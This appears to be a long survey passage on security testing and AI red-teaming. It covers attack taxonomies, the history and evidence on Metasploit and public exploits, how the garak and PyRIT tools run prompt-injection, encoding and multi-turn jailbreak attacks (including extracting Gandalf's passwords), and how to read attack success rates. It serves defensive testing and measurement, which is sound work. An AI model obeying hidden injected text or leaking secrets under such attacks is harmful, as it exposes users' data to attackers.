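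This approach works well for jailbreaks because the harm is in the reply. The hidden text instead causes harm through an action that the reply may not mention, and Maple and colleagues did not test agents or models with tools. AILuminate would need categories for harmful actions before testers could classify such attacks the same way. That is a good reason to extend the list of harms, but not to combine it with the list of attacks.

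Separate taxonomies can also limit the effects of political disputes. AI 600-1 accompanies NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), which the agency is revising. In July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove that framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. AI 600-1 has entries on closely related subjects, but AI 100-2 could stay much the same even if NIST changed or removed those entries. Countries also differ over what counts as harmful, and Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that AILuminate follows US cultural norms. A French regulator might want a different list of hazards but could still use the same list of attacks.

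Listing security flaws separately from harmful content does not make the security list neutral, because what counts as misuse in AI 100-2 depends on what each system's owner has forbidden. Separate lists could also make harmful content easier to neglect, since a company could adopt the list of attacks and ignore the list of content harms.

On balance, testers would do better to keep two lists, one of attacks and one of harms, and label every finding from both, with "none" allowed. The biased answer would then be labelled "no attack" and "bias", and the hidden text would be labelled "indirect prompt injection" and "private data sent to a stranger". The report could give a CVSS or AIVSS score for a breach, a separate rating for harmful content, and the name of the team responsible for each repair. The client would still have to decide whether a breach scored 6.5 should come before a biased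 answer, since none of these systems converts between security scores and harmful-content ratings.

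## Metasploit and the effects of free attack tools

Taxonomies and ranked lists name attacks, but testers need software to carry them out. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* describes garak to newcomers as doing "somewhat similar things" to Nmap and Metasploit, free tools that penetration testers have used for more than twenty years. That comparison is now a recommendation, but when Metasploit came out in 2003, many people thought it was neither safe nor legal to use, its creator HD Moore told Rapid7 (2019).

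### SATAN, Nmap and Nessus

In the early 1990s, Dan Farmer worked on security at Sun Microsystems. In Farrow (2014), *Interview with Dan Farmer*, he recalls spending a winter holiday breaking, with permission, into the workstations of Sun's chief executive and all but one of its 50 vice-presidents. Hardly anyone had published how intruders got into computers, so Farmer and the Dutch programmer Wietse Venema wrote a paper about it, and then a scanner called the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks (SATAN).

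SATAN looked for common security problems on a network and reported them without exploiting them. According to *What SATAN Is* (1995), it also offered a tutorial on each problem and how to fix it. The press was alarmed anyway. O'Reilly, which published a handbook for the tool, quotes the Oakland Tribune as saying, "It's like randomly mailing automatic rifles to 5000 addresses." Yet Brown (1995) reported in *California biker lets Satan ride out on the Internet* that every flaw SATAN looked for was already public. People worried that nobody would have to hunt for the information any more.

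Farmer had recently become head of security at Silicon Graphics. Shortly before the release, the company told him to give SATAN only to its customers, turn it into a product, drop it or leave, and he left. On 5 April 1995, the day SATAN came out, Silicon Graphics issued a list of patches for the flaws that SATAN scanned for. CIAC (1995), a US government computer security team, passed the list on. The date suggests that the free tool led the company to issue the list sooner, though it might have done so eventually anyway.

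Nmap followed in 1997. Gordon Lyon, known as Fyodor, wrote it to find the machines on a network and the services they offer. Renaud Deraison released Nessus, which checks machines for known flaws, in 1998. Nessus was open source until 2005, when Deraison's company, Tenable, closed the code of the next version. Users could keep the last open version, which other developers continued under the name OpenVAS, but they had no right to Tenable's later improvements.

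### How Metasploit works

A scanner reports that a machine seems to have a flaw, while Metasploit uses the flaw to break in. In 2003, Moore was a penetration tester at a small consulting firm that depended on exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) collected from the internet. Most of them were useless for professional work, according to *Metasploit and Money* (Moore, 2010). Their writers had built each one for a particular machine, left out the limits on what the flaw would let through, and included outdated code to run after the break-in. A tester whose target differed slightly had to take the program apart.

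Metasploit divides an attack into interchangeable modules. An exploit module targets one flaw. A payload is the code that runs after the exploit works, for example to show the tester the target's screen. An encoder rewrites the payload so that it meets the restrictions the flaw imposes. The tester chooses the modules and enters the target's address, and the framework assembles and delivers the attack.

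Metasploit 2.0, from April 2004, had 19 exploits and 27 payloads. These could be combined into at most 513 different attacks, though many pairs didn't fit, since a payload for Windows won't run on Linux. One new payload could improve many old exploits at once. Someone who discovered a flaw had to write only the exploit module, and every other tester could then run the same test.

To control quality, the developers also often rewrote a newcomer's first two or three modules completely, while leaving the credit with the newcomer. Experienced exploit writers still dismissed version 2.0 as a "script kiddie tool", meaning a tool for people who run others' attacks without understanding them. One early critic, known as spoonm, sent Moore a nasty email about the code and became the project's second developer.

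Rapid7, which sold a closed-source scanner called NeXpose, bought Metasploit in October 2009. *Does Metasploit Have a Future?* (Rubens, 2009) reported immediate fears for the open project. Moore (2009) assured users on the project's mailing list that Rapid7 would keep the permissive licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell the code. The company also promised to pay five full-time developers, according to Risky Business' *H D Moore sells Metasploit*. A few months later Moore, by then a Rapid7 employee, wrote that the project had gained contributors overall, though many existing developers had become less active. The promise held for at least five years, and Rapid7 (2014) describes a project that paid staff and volunteers still maintained.

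### Does public exploit code lead to more attacks?

Critics say that published exploits arm people who could not have written their own. Supporters reply that exploits help penetration testers, make a flaw seem real and push owners to fix it, according to SC Magazine's *Publishing exploits early doesn't encourage patching or help defense, data shows*. An owner can also run the exploit again after a repair to see whether it still works. Some of the sellers Knowles and colleagues interviewed said that firms left proofs of concept out of their reports so that clients would pay for a retest.

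In *Empirical Study of the Impact of Metasploit-Related Attacks*, Ramirez-Silva and Dacier (2007) looked for signs of Metasploit in four years of records from about 50 sets of honeypots in 30 countries. Honeypots are decoy computers that record attacks. The researchers ran Metasploit's exploit modules against their own honeypot, noted the traffic pattern each one left, and searched the records for matches. This produced about 19,000 groups of matching traffic, many of them probably unrelated to Metasploit. They kept 700 groups in which attacks peaked within five days of the module's release. Attacks in these groups were most common the day after release and largely stopped a day or two later. The researchers had expected script kiddies to spread the news gradually. Because the attacks started and stopped so quickly, they concluded that a small number of well-organised attackers were watching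 for new modules.

The filter weakens that conclusion because it would have excluded the attacks if script kiddies had taken up a module slowly and used it most in its third week. The burst was much shorter than the filter required, which is reasonable evidence that some attackers acted at once, but we cannot tell from the study how many attacks came later.

Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms to compare flaws that their discoverers announced publicly with flaws that they first reported privately. They explain in the LSE Business Review that attacks on the publicly announced flaws started and ended sooner, but the total number was about the same. They infer that defenders also reacted faster. However, the study concerns announcements, which may not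 include working code.

The largest study of exploit code is Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* (2021). Kenna, which sells software for deciding which flaws to fix first, commissioned the Cyentia Institute to analyse data from nearly 500 organisations. Of almost 60,000 flaws published from 2017 to 2020, 6.5% had public exploit code, attackers used 3.7%, and 1.3% fell into both groups. So attackers used 20% of the flaws with public code (1.3/6.5) and about 2.6% of those without (2.4/93.5), but about two-thirds of the flaws they used had no public code.

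Among attacked flaws, those with public exploit code had nearly 15 times as much attack activity as those without it. When the code came out before the vendor's patch, attacks came 98 days earlier on average than when it came out afterwards. The table, from Kenna Security and SC Magazine, compares how defenders did in these two cases.

| | Code before patch | Code after patch |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to fix | 63 days | 53 days |
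| Systems fixed within 3 months | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| Systems fixed within 12 months | 67.8% | 70.6% |
| Median time until a detection signature appeared | 27 days | 4 days |

Kenna concluded that publishing exploit code before a patch harms defenders. But the study was observational, and people may write exploits for the flaws that attackers would have chosen anyway, such as those in popular software. Limiting the comparison to flaws that let an attacker run code remotely raised the ratio from 15 to nearly 30, but did not remove the effect of popularity. The table shows that publishing early does not speed up repairs. Because both of its columns cover flaws with public exploit code, it does not show whether owners would have been slower to make repairs if nobody had ever published an exploit.

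The evidence on Metasploit's own modules also leaves cause and effect unclear. The Cyentia Institute reports that attackers are far more likely to use flaws with a Metasploit module than flaws with an exploit in Exploit DB, a public archive. VulnCheck found that 26% of modules matched a flaw that attackers were known to have used. Metasploit may make attacks easier, or its contributors may choose flaws that attackers already use.

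Defenders can also use public code in ways that these studies don't measure. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) describes a program that turns exploits into rules for detecting attacks. For 33 flaws, code that the program could have used was public a median of 22 days before a detection rule appeared in any of three widely used collections.

The case against publishing an exploit is fairly strong before a patch is released. It is much weaker afterwards, when system owners can also use the exploit to check their repairs.

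### How free tools changed testers' work

Metasploit gave beginners exploits that professionals had checked, with code that beginners could read to see how each one worked. Rapid7 also publishes Metasploitable, a deliberately vulnerable system to practise on, so testers at different firms could learn on the same tool and targets. Moore encouraged people on the project to be patient with ignorant questions because some of those who asked them later became developers.

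Free tools also lowered the cost of starting a testing business. In a survey of security tools quoted by Ramirez-Silva and Dacier, Lyon notes that similar commercial products "already existed for wealthy users on all sides of the ethical spectrum". A small firm could now run basic tests without buying such a product, although it still had to pay for the tester's time.

The same convenience let people run attacks that they could not have written or explained. In Linux Pro Magazine's *How hacking got easy*, a columnist recalls a friend's challenge to write an exploit for a flaw the columnist had called easy to attack. The columnist saw no point, since someone else would release one within weeks, and someone did. An expert can reasonably wait for other people's exploits, but a tester who doesn't know how a module works may have trouble working out why it failed. The owner may have fixed the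 flaw, a firewall may have blocked the attack, or the tester may have chosen the wrong settings. Only the first means that the system is safe from the flaw, but the tester could report all three as "not vulnerable".

### What carries over to language models

The training and low prices that Metasploit brought to penetration testing carry over easily to AI red-teaming. In *Red team your AI model with garak*, Aracan (2026) teaches Red Hat's readers to test an AI model, using the example of a company chatbot built on an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). Garak is free and has more than 190 probes, so a developer with no security background can run many attacks in an afternoon. As with Metasploit, that developer may not know why an attack failed.

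A stored prompt tests a repair less reliably than a Metasploit module does. Exploits can be unreliable, but a good module gives much the same result each time on the same version of a program. If it worked before a repair and fails afterwards, the owner has good evidence that the repair worked. A stored prompt, however, may succeed on only 10% of attempts. By default, garak sends each prompt five times, and a prompt with a 10% success rate fails all five times 59% of the time (0.9⁵). An owner who changed nothing could easily get a clean result on the second run. Even a real improvement may be narrow, because a filter can block the exact wording of a published prompt and let a paraphrase through.

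Prompts can also become less effective as developers train new models to resist them. In an example from NVIDIA, though, many more attacks hidden in encoded text worked on ChatGPT than on an older model. A new model may therefore be more or less vulnerable than old results suggest. A company that hosts its own model can also replace it for every user at once. Open-weight models are more like the software that Metasploit attacks, because old copies stay in use and a prompt that works on one of them will keep working.

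The dispute over whether to release attack tools has also spread to AI red-teaming. OpenAI built an attack model called GPT-Red to make GPT-5.6 more resistant to prompt injection, then kept it in-house. Ana Maria Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*, reports that the model works too well to release.

Some evidence suggests that restricting a powerful tool can help defenders, though it comes from ordinary software flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of large US organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding such flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) found that these firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian firms without access. The share that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4%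 before the launch, while the number exploited did not change. Anthropic chose the firms, so they may have differed in other ways, and nobody knows what an open release would have done. The restriction also hurt some independent researchers. Those who had worked only on these firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it and moved to other companies' products.

### Who owns the AI tools

The table shows who owned or maintained six of the main open-source tools in November 2026, according to Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026).

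| Tool | Owner or maintainer | Main use | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | Testing applications and agents during development | MIT |
| garak | NVIDIA | Scanning models for known weaknesses | Apache 2.0 |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | Writing attacks that take several turns | MIT |
| A.I.G | Tencent | Testing agents and the software around them | Apache 2.0 |
| AgentDojo | ETH Zurich | Research on prompt injection | MIT |
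| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute | General evaluations | MIT |

Larger security companies are buying the commercial tools as well. Zscaler owns SPLX, and CrowdStrike has announced a deal for Dreadnode.

Promptfoo was an independent company until OpenAI bought it in 2026. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* credits it with more than 125,000 developers and "30-plus" Fortune 500 companies as users. OpenAI says over 25% of the Fortune 500 use it, which would be at least 125 companies. OpenAI is building the technology into Frontier, its platform for AI agents. Both OpenAI and Promptfoo's founders have promised to continue the open-source project, and the founders said the sale would give them access to research on the models themselves. In November, the open-source edition was still free for up to 10,000 probes a month.

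Rapid7 made similar promises about Metasploit, but it did not make most of the software that Metasploit attacked. OpenAI makes models that Promptfoo's users test, so it has a reason to delay adding an attack that exposes flaws in its own products. NVIDIA, Microsoft and Tencent also develop language models, so they have the same conflict of interest. But these companies know more about how models fail than most outsiders do, and anyone can read the code and look for gaps.

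The licences offer some protection, because anyone willing to do the work can copy these tools and develop them independently, as the OpenVAS developers did with Nessus. But Moore thought an open project differs from its copies in its developers' knowledge of the code, its name and its community. OpenAI acquired Promptfoo's name and team, so a rival version would have to start with little more than the code.

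## How garak and PyRIT work

Garak and PyRIT both send prompts to an AI system, collect the answers and judge whether each answer is a failure. They differ mainly in who designs the test. Garak comes with many prompts and a way to judge the answers to each, so a user can start a scan with one command. PyRIT supplies parts, and the user decides how to combine them into an attack. Most of these parts have a counterpart in garak.

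| Job | garak | PyRIT |
|---|---|---|
| Connect to the system | Generator | Target |
| Supply the prompts | Probe | Dataset |
| Alter prompts before sending them | Buff | Converter |
| Judge the answers | Detector | Scorer |
| Run the test | Harness | Attack |
| Keep the record | Report and hit log | Memory |

### A garak scan from start to finish

Nmap sends packets of data to machines and analyses what comes back. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) explain in *garak* that they copied this design, using prompts in place of packets.

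A company that has built a coding assistant can use garak's probes to test whether the assistant recommends software packages that do not exist. These recommendations are a security problem because an attacker can register the invented name in a public archive, upload malicious code under it, and wait for programmers to install it.

The generator connects garak to the assistant. It can wrap a model on the company's own computers, a commercial model, or anything else that "takes prompts and returns text" (garak's *Key Concepts and Classes*). If the company connects garak to the underlying model instead of the finished assistant, the scan will miss the effect of the assistant's filters and hidden instructions. The default instructions in garak's configuration guide are "You are an AI model and this is a system prompt", unlike the instructions a real product would use.

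The probe supplies the prompts, which in this case ask for code. Each probe looks for one kind of weakness. Some could send thousands of prompts, but garak sets a soft limit of 256 for probes whose size can be adjusted. It sends each prompt five times, so a probe with 256 prompts collects 1,280 answers. The user can also add a buff, which changes the prompts, for example by paraphrasing or translating them. Garak uses no buffs by default.

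The detector scores each answer from 0 to 1, and the default threshold for a "hit", or successful attack, is 0.5. Some detectors look for keywords, while others are classifiers that recognise toxic language, for example. The probe's author chooses a main detector and sometimes extra ones, which garak skips unless the user asks for them.

In the version that Derczynski and colleagues describe, the detector for invented packages looks up each name in archives such as PyPI, the main public archive for Python. This is more objective than judging whether a paragraph is offensive. But once an attacker registers an invented name, the lookup finds it, and the detector passes the answer even though it is now more dangerous. The detector can also wrongly flag a real package if the assistant recommends one from the company's private archive.

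At the end of a run, garak produces a full log, a separate log of the hits and a summary that opens in a web browser. The full log contains every prompt, answer and score, so an auditor can check what the tester did. The summary can group the results by the OWASP list or another taxonomy, and Derczynski and colleagues warn that the choice of taxonomy changes the headline results. By default, each group gets the score of its worst probe. If a group has three probes and the system passes them on 100%, 98% and 40% of its answers, the group scores 40%, although the average is 79%.

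### How garak has changed since 2024

In 2024, garak's probes were only in English, and its developers said it did not cover problems in the wider system, such as poor access controls. NVIDIA now says it is suitable for testing anything from a bare model to a full application with filters and tools. Its more than 190 probes include some for images, audio, agents and attacks on the software that receives a model's output. According to the website AppSec Santa, version 0.14.1 introduced confidence intervals and version 0.15.0 added a probe that tests the tools an agent can use. Rubinlake's *Garak* dates version 0.15.0 to May 2026, and garak has since reached version 0.18.0.

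By default, garak now sends each prompt five times. According to NVIDIA, the default was ten in December 2024. The lower number makes scans cheaper but less sensitive. A prompt that works on 10% of attempts has a 59% chance of failing all five times, compared with a 35% chance of failing all ten. Users can change the setting back to ten.

Besides fixed prompts, garak has always had probes in which a second model writes the attacks and adapts them to the target's answers. Derczynski and colleagues trained a small model, GPT-2, to provoke toxic replies. It succeeded against all seven models they tried, at rates from 1.0% for GPT-3.5 to 26.7% for OPT 6.7B, an open-weight model. Garak saves successful attacks so that users can train the attacking model on them.

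Other software also relies on garak. Red Hat's *Test model safety with automated risk assessment* explains how to pass garak settings to Red Hat's testing service. NVIDIA's NeMo Auditor, which is in early access, runs garak's probes and detectors. Rubinlake, a consultancy, recommends garak for a baseline test before release but says its scores aren't enough to decide whether to release a product.

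### Sixty hits in 500 attempts

Say the company's scan uses 100 prompts and sends each one five times, which gives 500 attempts. The detector flags 60 answers, so the ASR is 60/500, or 12%. A rough 95% confidence interval is:

standard error = √(0.12 × 0.88 / 500) = 0.0145

interval = 0.12 ± 1.96 × 0.0145 = 9% to 15%

The interval indicates how much the ASR might change if the company repeated the scan with new prompts of the same kind. But the formula treats the 500 answers as independent, and the five answers to one prompt are probably similar. For example, the assistant may name real packages all five times when a prompt asks for code to do something common, but invent one every time when the task is obscure.

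In the extreme case, 12 prompts produce five hits each and the other 88 produce none. The repeats then add no information, because the other four answers to each prompt have the same result as the first. The company effectively has 100 observations, so the interval should be 6% to 18%.

Most cases fall in between. Statisticians measure how alike the answers to a prompt are with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the answers are independent and 1 if they are always the same. With five answers per prompt, 500 answers are as informative as 500 / (1 + 4ρ) independent ones.

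| ρ | Equivalent independent answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 9% to 15% |
| 0.5 | 167 | 7% to 17% |
| 1 | 100 | 6% to 18% |

If ρ is high, sending each prompt 50 times would barely narrow the interval. Writing more prompts would help much more.

Garak calculates its intervals with a method called the bootstrap, which needs at least 30 results. It draws 10,000 random samples from the scan's results and measures how much the ASR varies between them. Indeed's *Bootstrap confidence intervals for LLM evaluation* (2026) also recommends the bootstrap for language models, and calls repeated answers to the same input "clustered". To account for clustering, each draw has to take a whole prompt with all five of its answers. Drawing answers one at a time would give roughly 9% to 15% again, however similar the answers to each prompt were. Garak's reporting guide does not specify which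 way garak draws them, but a tester can recalculate the interval by prompt from the full log.

Garak also reports hit@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts with a prompt succeeds, averaged over all prompts. With five answers per prompt, hit@5 is the share of prompts that worked at least once. For the same ASR of 12%, hit@5 is 12% if the 60 hits come from 12 prompts that worked every time, and 60% if they come from 60 prompts that worked once each. The measure is useful because an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. It also gives a hint about ρ. If every answer had an independent 12% chance of being a hit, hit@5 would be about 47%, so a much lower figure means the hits are concentrated in a few prompts and the simple interval is too narrow.

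None of these calculations corrects for a bad judge. Suppose the assistant invented packages in 41 of its 500 answers. A detector that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of good answers would flag about 37 of the 41, plus 23 of the other 459. Those 60 hits give an ASR of 12%, with an interval of 9% to 15% that excludes the true rate of 8%. Garak can adjust its intervals if it has error rates for the detector. Otherwise, it treats the detector as perfect. According to garak's *Detector Quality Metrics*, the developers have not evaluated every detector. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) stresses that the ASR depends on the judge as well as the model.

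### Grades and comparisons

Garak also gives each result two grades from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), one for the pass rate itself and one for how it compares with other models. The comparison group, described in garak's *Calibration*, consists of recent models of various sizes, mostly open-weight, with no more than two from any provider. Garak subtracts the group's average pass rate from the target's and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, which measures how much the models' pass rates vary. The result is called a Z-score.

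The coding assistant passed on 88% of attempts. If the comparison models average 95% with a standard deviation of 5 points, its Z-score is −1.4, which garak would grade as much worse than average. If they average 70% with a standard deviation of 12 points, its Z-score is +1.5, or much better than average. The assistant invents just as many packages in both cases, so a security team needs the pass rate, though the relative grade might help a buyer choose between models.

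In garak's FAQ, the developers' answer to whether the results are scientifically valid begins with "No", and they add that scores from different probes cannot be meaningfully compared. The FAQ seems to predate the confidence intervals, which address part of the problem. Even with them, pass rates of 90% on both invented packages and toxic language do not mean that the two risks are equal, since one probe may have easier prompts.

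Derczynski and colleagues also argue that using garak as a benchmark would be pointless, because what counts as a failure depends on what the system is for. In their view, a model has no failures until someone sets a policy for what it may do. The relative grades are hard to reconcile with this view, since they rank each model against others without accounting for its purpose.

### The parts of PyRIT

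Microsoft's red team began PyRIT as a set of one-off scripts. *PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024) describes how the scripts grew into a toolkit with six parts that testers can use separately.

A target is anywhere PyRIT can send a message. It is usually the model under test, but it can also be a model that helps write the attack or judge the answers. A target can also send an email or add text to a web page that an AI system may later read, so testers can use PyRIT for indirect prompt injection.

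Datasets hold ready-made prompts and templates, and converters change the prompts before PyRIT sends them. A converter might translate a prompt, rephrase it, encode it, or turn it into speech or an image. Microsoft notes that testers can stack converters, for example to translate a prompt and then turn the translation into an image. With 100 prompts and ten converters, a tester can produce 1,000 messages using one converter at a time, or 9,000 using two different ones in sequence. The 9,000 messages still make only 100 different requests, so the total can make the testing look more thorough than it is. The answers will be clustered, much like garak's five answers to one prompt.

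PyRIT's memory records the conversations, including both the original prompt and the converted version. If a language model rephrased the prompt, running the converter again could produce a different message, so another tester would need the stored text to repeat the attack.

Scorers can return true or false, a number on a scale, or a category. They may use fixed rules, a classifier or a language model. Microsoft explains that a scorer gives feedback to the attack, such as whether a filter blocked the prompt or the attack achieved its objective.

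The last part brings the others together. Microsoft called it the orchestrator in 2024 and now calls it an attack. According to Rubinlake's *PyRIT*, version 1.0.0 also renamed other core concepts and dropped support for code written for earlier versions, so a client who wants a firm to repeat last year's test should ask which version that test used.

### An attack over several turns

An attack can be as simple as sending a list of converted prompts and scoring the answers. In a more complicated kind, one model holds a conversation with another:

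1. The tester writes an objective and instructions for an attacker model.
2. The attacker model writes a message, and PyRIT sends it to the target.
3. The target answers.
4. A scorer judges whether the answer meets the objective.
5. If it does not, the attacker model reads the conversation so far and writes a new message.

The loop continues until the attack succeeds or reaches a turn limit. Lopez Munoz and colleagues demonstrated it on Gandalf, a game by Lakera in which players try to get a chatbot to reveal a password. Gandalf has ten levels with increasingly strong defences. With GPT-4o as the attacker model, PyRIT obtained the passwords for the first four.

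Their published conversations also show that the scorer's verdict depends heavily on its instructions. In one, the chatbot gave the first level's password with one letter wrong, and the scorer counted this as a success because the answer contained something described as a password. In another, the chatbot listed letters from the second password without spelling it out, and the scorer again counted a success. A scorer that compared the answer with the real password would have rejected both, but testers rarely know the secret in advance when they attack a real product.

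Conversations also make the ASR ambiguous. If 8 of 20 conversations with a five-turn limit succeed after an average of three turns, and the other 12 reach the limit without succeeding, the attacker model has sent 8 × 3 + 12 × 5 = 84 messages. The ASR is then 40% per conversation but only about 10% per message. The rate per conversation is more useful, because earlier messages may have helped the last one succeed. But it is based on only 20 observations, so its rough 95% interval is 19% to 61%.

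### Microsoft's experience with PyRIT

Microsoft reported in 2024 that its red team had used PyRIT in more than 100 operations, including tests of its Copilot products. It also says PyRIT cut one Copilot exercise from weeks to hours. Both claims come from the tool's maker. They are plausible because software can send and score thousands of prompts far faster than people can, but they do not cover how many weaknesses PyRIT found that manual testers would have missed, or how long people spent checking the scores.

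The most detailed account concerns Phi-3, a family of small models that Microsoft was about to release openly. The red team spent six weeks preparing hundreds of prompts and testing candidate models in 15 categories of harm. Some tests imitated an attacker with little skill who asked directly for harmful content, and others imitated one who knew common jailbreaks. The developers retrained the models to fix the problems, and when the team tested them again, they gave fewer harmful answers in every category.

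The paper illustrates this with a chart of the rates before and after, and warns that the percentages are inflated because the team wrote its prompts to provoke harmful answers. Developers can also lower these rates more easily if they train a model on the prompts that testers later use to measure improvement, so a convincing comparison needs prompts that the developers have not seen.

In the red-teaming of Phi-3, PyRIT automated the conversations for the less skilled attacker, but people carried out the more sophisticated ones by hand. This fits Microsoft's position that PyRIT does not replace manual red-teaming. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming*, an outside assessment from June 2026, similarly calls it a "force multiplier" for testing how the models inside agents respond to manipulation.

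### A scanner and a kit

Reporting that a tester used garak is fairly informative if the report includes the version and settings, because garak's developers have made most of the other choices. Naming the tool is much less informative for PyRIT, because two firms could use it with different objectives, attacker models, converters and scorers, and share only the underlying code.

The tools are becoming more alike, however. PyRIT now offers standard scenarios that users can run at scale, which makes it more like a scanner (Microsoft, *User guide*). Microsoft (2025) also built PyRIT's attacks into its AI Red Teaming Agent, a service that automatically scans a model or application and reports an ASR. Garak, meanwhile, has added attacks that take several turns.

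The tools also share attacks. Rubinlake reports that version 1.0.0 of PyRIT included techniques copied from garak, such as one that makes a model produce output that attacks the web page displaying it. Copying techniques saves work and lets more people use a good test, but it makes agreement between the two tools less reassuring.

### What a clean result means

If garak's detector had flagged none of the coding assistant's 500 answers, the assistant might still invent packages. Even with a perfect detector and independent answers, its failure rate could be as high as about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. If the five answers to each prompt were always alike, the 500 answers would count as only 100 independent ones, and the limit would be about 3%. For an assistant that answers 10,000 similar requests a week, a 0.6% failure rate would mean about 60 bad answers a week, and a 3% rate about 300.

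These limits apply only to prompts like those in the probe, and garak's prompts are not a random sample of what programmers ask or attackers try. The company could fairly state that a specific version of garak, with specific settings, found no invented packages in 500 answers from a specific version of its assistant, but not that the assistant never invents packages, much less that it is secure.

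The company should also check that the scan worked. Garak leaves out answers it cannot score, so a test can end with no hits because it had no usable answers. Derczynski and colleagues could not get full results for Cohere's models because Cohere's service rejected the toxic prompts garak sent. Such a rejection may count in the filter's favour, but it does not show how the model behind the filter would respond.

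A clean result from PyRIT depends more on the tester than one from garak does. If an attack fails in all 20 test conversations, its true success rate could still be as high as about 14%. A different attacker model, better instructions or a longer conversation might succeed far more often. The attacker model may also have refused to write the messages, or the scorer may have missed a success.

When an attack fails against a product, the tester can run it on a system with a known weakness, such as an easy level of Gandalf. If it fails there too, the first failure is almost no evidence that the product is secure. If it succeeds, the tester can at least say that a working attack did not achieve its objective against the product in 20 conversations.

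Neither tool's ASR can show by itself that one product is safer than another. *Comparison requires valid measurement* argues that many such comparisons are between unlike things or rely on poor measurements. If one company's garak scan gives 2% and a competitor's PyRIT attack gives 40%, the first company's product isn't necessarily safer, because the competitor may have run a harder test.

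## Whether penetration testers and scanners agree

Ordinary software usually responds to the same attack in the same way, so penetration testers have one fewer reason to disagree than AI red-teamers. Penetration testers still disagree a good deal, especially when they have to decide for themselves where to look.

### Eleven scanners on one website

In *Why Johnny Can't Pentest*, Doupé, Cova and Vigna (2010) built a photo-sharing website called WackoPicko, planted 16 flaws in it and attacked it with eleven scanners. Three of the scanners were free, and the others cost up to $32,500. The researchers ran each scanner in three ways. They first gave it only the home page's address, then added a username and password, and finally browsed the site themselves while the scanner recorded the pages they visited.

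No scanner found more than six of the 16 flaws, and the weakest found two. Together they found only eight. Acunetix and Burp found six each, but only Burp found the flaw that let a visitor run commands on the server. It did so by inserting a slow command and measuring how much longer the page took to load.

The results also depended on how much work the user did. N-Stalker found three flaws when given only the home page, and another three after the researchers had clicked through the site. Two firms could therefore use the same scanner and deliver different reports.

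All eleven scanners missed the other eight flaws. Some were in parts of the site the scanners could not reach because they failed to create an account or upload a picture. Finding others required understanding what the site was supposed to allow. For example, a customer could apply the same coupon repeatedly until an order cost nothing, but a scanner cannot determine whether the shop meant to allow this. NTOSpider logged in as the administrator by guessing the password "admin", but did not report it as a flaw.

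A client who bought all eleven scanners would still not have learned about half of the 16 flaws, because no scanner found them. A group of students with average security skills found 15 of the 16.

The scanners differed most in their false alarms. Milescan raised none, while Webinspect raised 317 in one run, largely because it mistook ordinary web addresses for leaked file locations. Anyone measuring overlap between scanners has to remove false alarms first, or a scanner that raises many will seem to disagree with all the others.

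The scanners in this test are now more than 15 years old, and Doupé and colleagues deliberately made parts of their site hard to explore, so the scanners' totals are weak evidence about current products.

### People with a small target

Researchers have also given people the same code or website to examine. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013) asked developers to find flaws planted in the web application Anchor CMS. Studies of this kind generally find that reviewers spot some familiar flaws but miss many others.

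*Penetration Testing and Low-Cost Freelancing* describes an informal experiment in which the author hired seven freelancers to test one login form. The form had two serious flaws, either of which would let an attacker in. First, the website sent every visitor a code that granted administrator access. A typing error made browsers ignore the code, but a tester who read the website's response could enter it by hand. Second, the response also included a tangled database query with a password hidden in it.

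Five freelancers found neither flaw. One found the first and another found the second, so the two successful testers had an overlap of zero.

Even the second tester only partly succeeded. The tester got in by typing a string commonly used to test for SQL injection, and reported SQL injection, but the string worked because the author had chosen it as the hidden password. A developer who relied on the report could have fixed the wrong problem.

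The experiment is weak evidence about professional testing. Six of the seven freelancers charged $100 or less, and the author designed the flaws so that automated tools would miss them. The target was also a single form, so one lucky guess could double a tester's score.

XBOW, which sells an AI system for penetration testing, recruited better-qualified people for a trial. Its founder, de Moor (2024), describes the trial in *XBOW now matches the capabilities of a top human pentester*. Five professionals had 40 hours to solve 104 exercises. Penetration-testing firms wrote the exercises for the trial, so nobody could look up the answers. To solve one, a tester had to break in and retrieve a hidden piece of text, so there was little doubt about whether the attack had worked.

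Five penetration testers together solved 87.5% of the exercises. The most senior solved 85% and the next most senior solved 59%. The other three were two senior testers and one junior. XBOW's system solved 85% in 28 minutes.

The top two testers solved about 88 and 61 exercises, and the whole group solved 91. The other four testers therefore added only three exercises to the leader's 88, so the leader had also solved at least 58 of the second tester's 61. The overlap between these two, measured as the share of exercises solved by either that both solved, is an estimated 64% to 69% (58/91 to 61/88).

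The second tester solved at most three of the 16 exercises that the leader missed. If their successes had been independent, the number would have been about nine. The testers seem to have differed mainly in skill, with the weaker one solving an easier subset of the same exercises.

XBOW had a commercial interest in showing that its system could match an expert. It had less reason to distort how much the human testers' results overlapped, which de Moor does not discuss. But the exercises made agreement easier because the testers knew every exercise contained a flaw.

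### Ten professionals on a live network

Testers on a real network have to choose their own targets. For *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) paid ten professionals $2,000 each to attack a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. Each had up to ten hours of active testing over four days.

The ten testers made 69 valid findings, which covered 49 different flaws. Eight testers found that anyone could take over a Windows machine through a remote-control device, and six found a Dell management device that still had its factory password. Most of the other flaws had only one or two finders.

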